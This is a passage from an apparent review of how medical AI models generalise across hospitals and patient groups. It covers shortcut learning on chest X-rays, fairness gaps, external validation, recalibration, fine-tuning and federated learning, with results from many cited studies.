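The comparisons above are between scanners or hospitals, and their averages can hide a loss of accuracy for one group of patients. The best-known example of this problem comes from outside medicine and involves pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network, whereas distillation trains a new one. Hooker and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, pruned a network that classified photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of its parameters lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. Errors rose by about 25% overall, but the increase ranged from 8% to 49% across groups defined by sex and age.

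*A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning* (2022) found that pruning hurt performance most for groups with few training examples, for which the original network already did badly. Patients missing from a hospital's dataset would be in the same position. However, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that careful training could avoid added bias with up to 90% of the parameters removed.

Whether distilled medical models behave in this way needs to be tested directly, with results reported for each patient group. The closest evidence here compares organs rather than patient groups. *From Performance to Practice* (2026) distilled a network that outlines structures in scans. On abdominal CT, the smaller network outlined large organs almost as well as the larger one did, but it lost more accuracy on small or faint organs. Compared with training an equally small network without a teacher,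 distillation helped most with those small or faint organs. Distillation may therefore reduce the uneven loss of accuracy that comes from using a small network.

### Distilling the dataset instead of the model

Dataset distillation has a similar name but compresses the training data. The method starts with a few artificial images per diagnosis and adjusts their pixels until a network trained on them closely resembles one trained on the full dataset. One version records how a network's parameters change as it trains on real images, then adjusts the artificial images until training on them produces the same changes. Unlike synthetic patients, the resulting images need not look like real scans.

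Li, Ogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation for Medical Dataset Sharing*, proposed dataset distillation as a way for hospitals to share COVID-19 X-rays without the cost and privacy risk of sending the originals. *Dataset Distillation in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested it on eight public datasets and concluded that it could shrink them greatly without loss of accuracy, but the test images came from the same collections. How well the distilled images work can also depend on the network trained on them. In a comparison on tissue images in *Progressive trajectory matching for medical dataset distillation* (2024), one established method gave 58% accuracy with a simple convolutional network and 34% with ResNet-18. A hospital that receives a distilled dataset may therefore be limited in which models it can use.

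Only one experiment here tested models at other hospitals. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) condensed clinical records from individual hospitals and tested the resulting models elsewhere, in four pairings of hospitals. Models trained on the condensed records did better at the new hospital than models trained on the real ones. The researchers suggest that condensing helps a model learn more general patterns. Condensing, like training a generator only on local scans, adds no information about other patients, so the gain more likely comes from losing details peculiar to the first hospital.

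## Tests of finished models at other hospitals and on other patient groups

Many of the experiments above included a test at another hospital, usually to compare one way of training with another. Researchers can also use this kind of test to check a finished model. They leave its parameters and ideally its threshold unchanged, run it on patients from elsewhere, and compare the results with those from the original hospital.

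When a model is less accurate at a new hospital or on a new patient group, the cause is hard to identify because patients, scanners and labels usually all differ at the same time. If the AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the model may have relied on a shortcut, or the new patients may have milder disease. Chance can also produce a drop of that size when few of the test patients have the condition.

In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The researchers examined the date of the scans, vaccination, age, sex and severity of disease, but concluded only that the model may not generalise well. Finding the cause of the drop would take a further experiment that changes one factor at a time.

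### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first large tests of a medical AI model at other hospitals. They trained a network pretrained on ImageNet to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They then tested each version on new patients from those hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

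| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital models did significantly worse at the other training hospital. The columns of the table are more informative than the rows because each column compares models on the same patients. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai, but only 0.033 lower than the model trained at NIH. More than half of its apparent loss was therefore because the NIH X-rays were harder for both models. The NIH model scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but 0.107 lower than the model trained at Mount Sinai.

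Neither single-hospital model did significantly worse in Indiana. But only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model there ran from 0.67 to 0.84, so the test could have missed a real drop in performance.

The highest AUC in the table, 0.931, overstates how well the model trained on both hospitals detects pneumonia. Within each hospital, that model did about as well as the one trained on that hospital alone. Its higher combined score came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly due to the first score being inflated. On the Indiana patients, the model trained on both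 hospitals had the highest AUC of the three, although the confidence intervals overlap.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital. A separate network did this correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, relying partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital, because it could do so with at least 95% certainty from most single regions of an NIH image.

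Zech and colleagues then isolated the effect of disease rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
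| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted disease, the better the models scored on internal tests. When the hospitals had equal disease rates, the internal and external scores were almost the same. The internal scores were clearly inflated, but the lower scores in Indiana are less certain because each has a margin of error of about ±0.09 or ±0.10.

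The same problem can arise within a single hospital. A network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so a model could predict it more accurately by recognising the machine.

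The Mount Sinai model also cleared few patients without pneumonia at other hospitals when it had to catch nearly all cases, a practical problem that the AUC did not show. The researchers set a new threshold for each test set so that the model would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. It then correctly cleared 43% of patients without pneumonia at its own hospital, 18% at NIH and only 9% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is unstable because, with only 39 pneumonia cases, the threshold depends on the one or two hardest to detect.

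Even this study could not fully explain the losses in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average, and most were inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other two sites used.

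### COVID-19 models and the limits of external tests

Two years later, many research groups built COVID-19 detectors from datasets in which the COVID-19 X-rays and the other X-rays came from entirely different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset, with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from the NIH. A model trained on it did well on held-back images from those sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

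The researchers tested other explanations before attributing the drop in performance to shortcuts. Simpler models lost just as much performance, so an overly complex network was not the cause. Another possible explanation was a difference in labels, because published images tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

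The researchers next looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted text markers, arrows and the edges of the image. A generative network trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs.

Such maps show only which parts of an image may influence a model, so the researchers edited images to confirm the effect. When they swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than after swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of another negative image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, so they show that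 the model can use such features, but not how often it does.

Some shortcuts can still work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that some differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both collections, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. If either sex or beam direction is linked to COVID-19 in both collections, a model that uses it will pass the external test. Zech and colleagues make the same point about chest drains. A model that detects drains could do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients.

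For this reason, some researchers test models on images with the medically relevant part removed, as Haynes and colleagues did with COVID-19. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the lungs on Spanish chest X-rays with a box. Networks trained and tested on these images still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Models given only birth year, sex and beam direction had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60, so this information could account for only part of the result. The box may also leave some real signs of illness visible.

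Networks trained on whole X-rays did better when the lungs were removed from the images than when only the lungs were visible. The same test was more reassuring for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.44, no better than guessing, with a box covering it.

### Seven networks across four collections

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the choice of network matters. They trained seven convolutional networks on each of four large X-ray collections and tested each trained model on all four. They used only X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front, to remove one known difference between the collections. The next table shows their AUCs averaged over the seven networks and six labels, such as pneumonia and pneumothorax.

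| Trained on | Tested on Stanford | Boston | NIH | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Boston | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Spain | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

No network was reliably the best on images from outside the collection it was trained on. Models trained on the NIH collection worked fairly well on the Spanish one, and vice versa, but performance on several other combinations of training and test collections was close to chance.

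The largest of these losses probably overstate the problem. Krones's ResNet-50, trained on NIH images, scored 0.71 at Stanford, where Rafferty and Rajan's NIH models averaged 0.51. Moroianu and colleagues' Boston model scored 0.70 at Stanford, compared with 0.52 for Rafferty and Rajan's. The studies used different labels and selections of images, but Rafferty and Rajan also trained each network only once, and their results varied widely. Of their networks trained on Stanford images, one scored 0.88 on the Spanish images and another 0.54. Testing one network at one outside hospital could therefore give a misleading result.

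Rafferty and Rajan kept each model's thresholds fixed when they tested it at another hospital, as a hospital would if it installed the model without adjusting it. In most of these outside tests, the models flagged far too many people. A ResNet-50 trained at Stanford averaged 84% sensitivity and 79% specificity there. In Boston, its sensitivity rose to 90% but its specificity fell to 32%, so it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the patients without a given condition. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, describes a milder form of the same pattern, with specificity up to 24% lower at outside hospitals and sensitivity mostly above 85%.

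### Clinical records

Models built on records can also fail elsewhere, even though records contain no scanner marks. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in trials of antipsychotic drugs. They used data on 1,513 patients from five international trials, with 217 predictors covering symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. All the trials measured symptoms on the same scale, so differences in labelling were much smaller than in the X-ray studies.

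The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 0.50 for guessing. It was 0.72 when they tested each model on its own training patients and 0.60 in cross-validation within the same trial. When they applied each model to the other four trials, balanced accuracy averaged 0.54 and was better than chance in only three of the 20 pairings of model and trial. Models trained on four trials together and tested on the fifth also averaged 0.54.

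The fall from 0.72 to 0.54 combines two problems. The first 12 points were lost within the same trial, so they came from overfitting. The trials had between 99 and 481 patients each. With 217 predictors and an *R*² of 0.1, the formula in the section on statistics would require about 18,000 patients. The researchers' method shrinks coefficients and drops many of them, which lowers the requirement, but a few hundred patients is still very few.

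Performance fell by only 6 more points when tested on another trial, though it had little room left to fall. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been too different, since one trial enrolled people in their first episode, others people with chronic illness, and another only teenagers. The trial data may also have lacked the most important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on details of each trial, such as how it recruited patients. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of something that was the same for everyone in it.

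Two tests reported in late 2026 had better results than their headlines suggest. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of a model that estimates health risks in pregnancy from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. Its developers trained it on public Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

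| Measure | Asian data | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 96% | 75% |
| Average calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

The fall in AUC is too large to be chance, but the model still ranked cases well, and its AUC of 0.865 is higher than most of the X-ray results above. Calibration worsened more, with predicted risks differing from the observed rates by an average of 23 percentage points, so a midwife could not have taken them literally.

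Yesil emphasizes the results for the third of patients with the highest blood glucose. In this group, the AUC was 0.581 and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of the patients who were not at high risk. The false alarms are a serious fault. The low AUC is harder to interpret, because its interval runs from 0.43 to 0.73. Glucose is also one of the model's main inputs, and it can do little to distinguish between patients in a group chosen for high glucose. The AUC would therefore fall somewhat in such a group even at the original hospitals.

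The choice of training data made a large difference in Nigeria, where models trained on one public source had an AUC of 0.920 and those trained on another had 0.816. Logistic regression lost less performance than the more complex combination of models, which fits the earlier simulations of small samples.

The second case is a model that predicts liver injury in children in Nanjing, China, who have pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.914 on the training patients, 0.829 on held-back patients and 0.755 on 640 children from a separate hospital. The larger drop was again between the training patients and the held-back patients from the same source.

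Liver injury was rare, with 55 cases among 1,321 children. If it was equally common at the second hospital, about 27 of the 640 children there had it. A standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.86 for the external AUC, which includes the internal result of 0.829. The internal result may also be too high, because the developers chose the best of ten model types. It would take many more cases to establish whether the model works less well at the second hospital.

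The difference in the rate of liver injury could cause more trouble than the change in AUC. *Development of a nomogram to predict acute liver injury in children* (Xiong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 cases among 964 children with the same kind of pneumonia at a hospital in Wuhan, or 13.6%, compared with 4.2% in Nanjing. A model calibrated in Nanjing would underestimate the risk in Wuhan by a wide margin, whether the children or the definitions differed.

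### Accuracy for different groups of patients

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that chest X-ray models miss disease in Black patients more often than in others. Developers have methods to reduce such differences, and Yang and colleagues tested whether the reductions last when a model is moved to another hospital.

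Researchers trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four labels: pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and "no finding". For each label, the researchers compared patients by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error, which is missing a disease or, for "no finding", declaring a sick patient healthy.

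With ordinary training, all the tasks showed gaps between groups, reaching 30 percentage points for age. The researchers then froze each network's features and trained a classifier to predict the patient's group from them. Fairness gaps tended to be larger when the features predicted the group more accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label. As with site signatures, this doesn't prove that the networks used age as a shortcut, because age is also related to real disease.

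In Boston, ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Resampling, which evens out the groups in the training data, reduced such gaps in some cases. GroupDRO and DANN closed the gap almost completely with little loss of AUC. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the worst results, and DANN penalises the network if its features reveal the patient's group.

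For the "no finding" label, networks with smaller fairness gaps, meaning more equal error rates between groups, had larger differences in calibration between those groups. This happens because, as described earlier, equal error rates make a positive result more reliable in the group where disease is more common.

Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston networks on five outside collections, two from NIH and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic they examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. Fairness carried over well in about half of the combinations, such as fluid around the lungs and age, where the correlation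 between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. A hospital can't know in advance whether fairness will carry over in its own case.

A simple equation shows why a fair model can become unfair:

new gap = old gap + (*d*₁ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the changes in the two groups' error rates at the new hospital. A model can start with no gap and develop one if the move harms one group more than the other. In one example, a network trained at Stanford declared sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Training for fairness at Stanford could not have removed a difference that did not exist there.

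The researchers also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the first hospital's data. They kept the networks with a satisfactory AUC, tried different rules for choosing among them, and measured the resulting gaps in 42 outside comparisons. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN did best on average of the training methods.

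This result differs from the poor one on Camelyon17, where networks were trained to hide which hospital an image came from. The method here is similar, but it hides the patient's age, race or sex, and the researchers kept only networks whose accuracy remained high. Hiding such information can still be wrong for some diseases. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex is a real cause of the difference in risk.

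Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the evidence on whether racial fairness carries over comes from one outside hospital. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each dataset, and a hospital that kept the old threshold could see different gaps. They found similar gaps with skin and retina photographs, but there they compared patients by age and sex, not race. The skin results therefore do not show how well the models work on dark skin, which is rare in the large dermatology collections described earlier.

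### Whether balanced data are enough

A common proposal is to balance the training data so that each hospital or patient group supplies similar proportions of sick and healthy people. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study collect both positive and negative cases. The experiment by Zech and colleagues is the best evidence for this advice. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, recognising the hospital no longer helped the model, and its internal test score was no longer inflated.

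Models trained on DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset also failed on outside images, even though all of its X-rays came from the Valencia region. Its positive and negative cases came from separate collections, one covering many hospitals and the other a single hospital in earlier years. The experiment therefore did not test the researchers' recommendation to balance cases within each hospital, and its result is not evidence against doing so.

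The stronger objection is that equal numbers of patients can still differ in ways that affect the diagnosis. Labels are one example. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check a sample of the labels in the Boston and Stanford collections, and the radiologists disagreed with many of them. Software had extracted these labels from written reports, and in one case it recorded pneumonia although the report said that nothing suggested it. Balancing the number of pneumonia labels does not correct such errors, and if one hospital's software makes more of them than another's, a balanced dataset still teaches the model two different definitions of pneumonia.

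*Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* shows how much the method of labelling may matter. The researchers tested networks that classified children's X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. On a public dataset from Guangzhou, the best network had an average F1 of 0.84. On images from a hospital in Hainan, where the diagnosis combined tests for the microbe, imaging and clinical examination, average F1 was up to 0.19 lower, depending on the network, and F1 for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower. The researchers concluded that the good results on the public data were spurious. However, the hospital and patients also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

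Differences in disease stage cause a similar problem. In Zech and colleagues' study, all the Indiana patients were outpatients and most Mount Sinai patients were inpatients. Pneumonia may look different in the two groups even if it is equally common in both. In the schizophrenia trials, a model trained on four groups of patients combined did not work on the fifth.

Image quality can also differ between groups. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between demographic groups in both the X-ray images and disease rates, even within one collection. Resampling changes how often the network trains on each group but doesn't change the images, which may be why it closed the gaps in Boston less consistently than GroupDRO and DANN did.

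Balancing disease rates across hospitals is worth doing, especially when those rates differ widely, because otherwise a model can use the hospital a scan came from as a shortcut for predicting disease. Balancing cannot correct for differences in what hospitals' labels mean or make up for stages of disease missing from the scans.

### Models that held up elsewhere

Some models have done at least as well at outside hospitals as at their own. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* describes a network that sorts children's X-rays into the World Health Organization's categories of pneumonia. The developers trained it on images from the PERCH study. Its AUCs were 5% to 11% higher on a separate set of WHO images than on PERCH.

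The researchers traced the higher score on the WHO images to the labels. Human readers had agreed with each other on a larger share of those images, and within PERCH, the network also did better on the images on which the readers agreed. Both results suggest that the WHO images were easier to classify. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the network had become more accurate in a new setting, though it does show that the network had learned something that applied to both sets.

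In *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images*, a network that distinguished pneumonia from normal X-rays had an AUC of 0.995 at first and 0.984 in a second group of patients. Separating clearly ill people from healthy ones is easier than separating two kinds of pneumonia, the task on which the performance of the networks in the Hainan study dropped most. The dental X-ray model that Rahman and Bagci tested in two Bangladeshi clinics also maintained its performance, but both clinics used identical equipment.

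In each of these successes, the labels were clear, the condition was easy to see or the machines were similar. None depended on an unusual training method, and the tests of the pneumonia networks were fairly easy. A score at an outside hospital can therefore make a model look better than it is, as well as worse.

Comparing the model with a locally trained one on the same test patients corrects for some of this. Rafferty and Rajan's NIH networks averaged 0.82 on the Spanish X-rays, well above their 0.51 at Stanford but below the 0.94 averaged by networks trained in Spain. Part of the Spanish networks' advantage may come from shortcuts in the Spanish data, such as those that Sourget and colleagues found when they covered the lungs, so using the American networks in Spain probably lowers performance by somewhat less than 0.12.

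## Studies that add hospitals or adapt a model with local data

If a model does badly on a hospital's own patients, the hospital can use those patients' records to adjust the model instead of rejecting it. Developers can also train on data from more hospitals from the start. Both remedies add information about patients missing from the original dataset.

### A COVID-19 model at four NHS trusts

In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared ways for one hospital to adopt another's model. They used the records of emergency patients at four NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. A small neural network estimated from vital signs and routine blood tests whether a patient had COVID-19. The researchers trained one network per trust and set its threshold to detect 85% of cases. They then tested each network at the other trusts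 in three ways: unchanged, with a new local threshold, and after fine-tuning on local patients.

The table averages the results of the networks from the other three trusts. The last column shows the results of a network trained at the trust itself.

| Trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUC, unchanged or new threshold | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, trained locally |
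|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

The new threshold raised sensitivity by 12 points in Portsmouth and 17 in Birmingham. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUC, so detecting more cases also meant more false alarms. Fine-tuning raised the AUC by at most 0.02 and gave about the same sensitivity as the new threshold. For a hospital worried mainly about missed cases, changing the threshold was the simplest fix and gave most of the benefit.

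Setting the threshold used data from 236 local patients in Bedfordshire (30 with COVID-19), 2,059 in Birmingham (93) and 7,579 in Portsmouth (439). Fine-tuning used the same patients plus about 350 more in Bedfordshire, 3,100 in Birmingham and 11,400 in Portsmouth. Oxford used a larger pool, mostly patients from before the pandemic. A hospital can change the threshold of almost any product, but it can fine-tune only if the developer provides the network's parameters.

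At the three larger trusts, a network trained locally on twice as many patients did slightly better than a fine-tuned one. At Bedfordshire, the trust most like a small hospital, the fine-tuned networks did better. But its test set had only 29 patients with COVID-19, too few to show that the difference between 0.925 and 0.902 is real.

Yang and colleagues describe all the methods as clinically effective because more than 95.9% of negative results were correct. In Birmingham, however, only 4.4% of the test patients had COVID-19, so calling every patient negative would have been correct 95.6% of the time. The "unchanged" networks also relied on local data, because the researchers rescaled every measurement using the average and spread at the hospital where they tested the network, which removes simple differences between laboratories.

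### From Oxford to Vietnam

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024), the same group then trained a network in Oxford and tested it at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam. They used only the 14 measurements available in both countries. With these measurements, models trained in Oxford had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.82 at the four British trusts.

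For fine-tuning, the researchers used the earliest 20% of patients at one Vietnamese hospital (about 360 people in Ho Chi Minh City or 320 in Hanoi). They used the next 20% to set the threshold, then tested on that hospital's later patients and on patients from the other hospital. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on the same local patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| Network | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
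|---|---|---|
| Oxford, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Oxford, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

The unchanged network performed close to chance. In Ho Chi Minh City it detected 91% of cases but also flagged 86% of the patients without COVID-19. Fine-tuning it on data from a few hundred local patients improved it considerably. The British training still helped in Ho Chi Minh City, where the fine-tuned network scored 0.043 higher than the local one, but it made no clear difference in Hanoi.

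Even the best of these networks would be a poor diagnostic test, and the model's British origin only partly explains this. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and those without COVID-19 typically had another infection. British emergency departments also see patients with injuries such as broken legs, which are easier to distinguish from COVID-19 than bacterial pneumonia is. Networks trained in Vietnam also reached only about 0.66, although they had so few training patients that more data might improve the results there.

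Some of the problem may have come from data-entry errors. The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Yang and colleagues suspect that someone entered the value in grams per decilitre, which would make it a tenth of the correct figure. They left such values in to keep the test realistic. A hospital could correct them before spending anything on fine-tuning.

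The most encouraging result for small hospitals is that the network fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City scored 0.653 in Hanoi, as high as the network fine-tuned on Hanoi's own patients. A hospital without enough data might use a model adapted at a similar hospital nearby, though this result comes from one pair of hospitals and one disease.

### Correcting the risks but not the ranking

Some models, like the one for pregnant women in Nigeria, rank patients well at a new hospital but give the wrong risks. Recalibration corrects this with two numbers. The hospital converts each risk *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and calculates

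new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The intercept *a* moves all the risks up or down. The slope *b* pulls them together if it is below 1 and spreads them out if it is above 1. The hospital estimates both by fitting a logistic regression to local patients with known outcomes, using the old log-odds as the only predictor. The earlier correction for a changed disease rate is the special case where *b* is 1.

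Suppose the hospital finds an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.5. A predicted risk of 80% becomes 42%, 50% becomes 27%, and 10% becomes 11%. The formula lowers the high risks most because the old model exaggerated those most.

The three patients stay in the same order, as any others would, because with a positive slope a higher old risk always gives a higher new one, so the AUC cannot change. In Hanoi, where the unchanged Oxford network had an AUC of 0.515, the fitted slope would be close to zero, so every patient would get a risk near 65%, the share of patients there who had COVID-19. Those risks would be well calibrated but useless for deciding whom to isolate. Fine-tuning can change the order because it changes how much weight the network gives to each measurement.

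Fitting an intercept and a slope takes far fewer patients than fitting a whole network, but the estimates can still be imprecise. With 100 local patients, 20 of whom have the disease, the hospital can only place its average risk between about 13% and 29%. The slope adds further uncertainty.

### Training at many hospitals without moving the data

Local adjustment must be repeated at each hospital. The alternative is to train a model on data from so many hospitals that a new one is likely to resemble some of them. For rare diseases, combining data from many hospitals may be the only way to collect enough patients. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, which is about anal cancer, points out that genetic testing now divides even common cancers into rare subtypes.

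Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans. Federated learning avoids the problem by moving the model instead:

1. A central server sends every hospital the same starting network.
2. Each hospital trains the network on its own patients for a while.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters, but no scans or records.
4. The server averages the parameters into a new network and sends it out for the next round.

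The standard method weights each hospital by its number of patients. If three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for some parameter, the server's new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.44. The smallest hospital has a tenth of the influence, so the shared network may work least well for its patients.

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, ran this process with 71 sites on six continents. The network learned to outline three regions of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI. It started from a public model trained on 231 patients from 16 sites. An intermediate version used 2,471 patients from 35 sites, and the final stage used 6,314.

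On patients from six sites that took no part in the training, the final network's Dice scores for the three regions were 15%, 27% and 16% higher than the public model's. The 27% gain was for the tumour core, the part that surgeons aim to remove. This is strong evidence that training on more patients from more hospitals improves results at sites that supplied no training data. However, the effects of adding patients and adding hospitals can't be separated, because both numbers increased together.

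Most of the gain came early, and increasing the number of patients from 2,471 to 6,314 brought no statistically significant improvement on the outside scans. The intermediate network's outlines already differed from the experts' by no more than experts differ from each other, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also trained separate networks at the four largest sites, each starting from the public model. The combined outputs of these networks were not significantly worse than those of the final federated network, so a few large centres may be enough for a task like this one.

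Federated learning also makes errors harder to find, because nobody can look at another hospital's scans. One site had supplied faulty outlines, and Pati and colleagues identified subtle problems like this only after training had finished. The shared network did not seem to perform worse, probably because one site among so many had little influence on it.

A later study in the same field, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for caution. It tested 41 competing models on brain tumour scans from 32 institutions. The developers had trained the models on scans pooled from several hospitals. The models did well on average, but performance dropped at some institutions, and even the top-ranked model failed badly on individual patients. Zenk and colleagues conclude that such models may still need adapting to each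 institution before wide use. The competition also simulated federated training. Adjusting how much each hospital counted during training improved the tumour outlines, and using only some of the hospitals in each round saved time, because a round lasts until the slowest hospital finishes.

### When another hospital makes a model worse

In the NHS study, a network trained on data from all four trusts did not beat networks trained at a single trust and used unchanged. Its average AUC was lower at three trusts and about the same in Birmingham. The researchers had rescaled its training data as one pool but each trust's test data separately, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The approach has been tested more thoroughly on chest X-rays.

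Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used the same four American and Spanish X-ray collections as Rafferty and Rajan. They trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both on held-back patients from the two. They calculated accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and compared the networks on the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital reduced this lowest accuracy in 43% of comparisons (47 of 108), even though only the second network had trained on X-rays from both hospitals. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%.

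The cause is the link between hospital and disease that Zech and colleagues found. Fluid around the lungs appears in 40.3% of the Stanford X-rays and 6.0% of the Spanish ones. Suppose a developer trains a network on 10,000 X-rays from each, and a faint shadow is 3.3 times as common in patients with fluid as in those without. For an X-ray with that shadow, a network that ignores the hospital would estimate a 50% risk of fluid. A network that recognises the hospital would estimate 69% for a Stanford patient and 17% for a Spanish patient.

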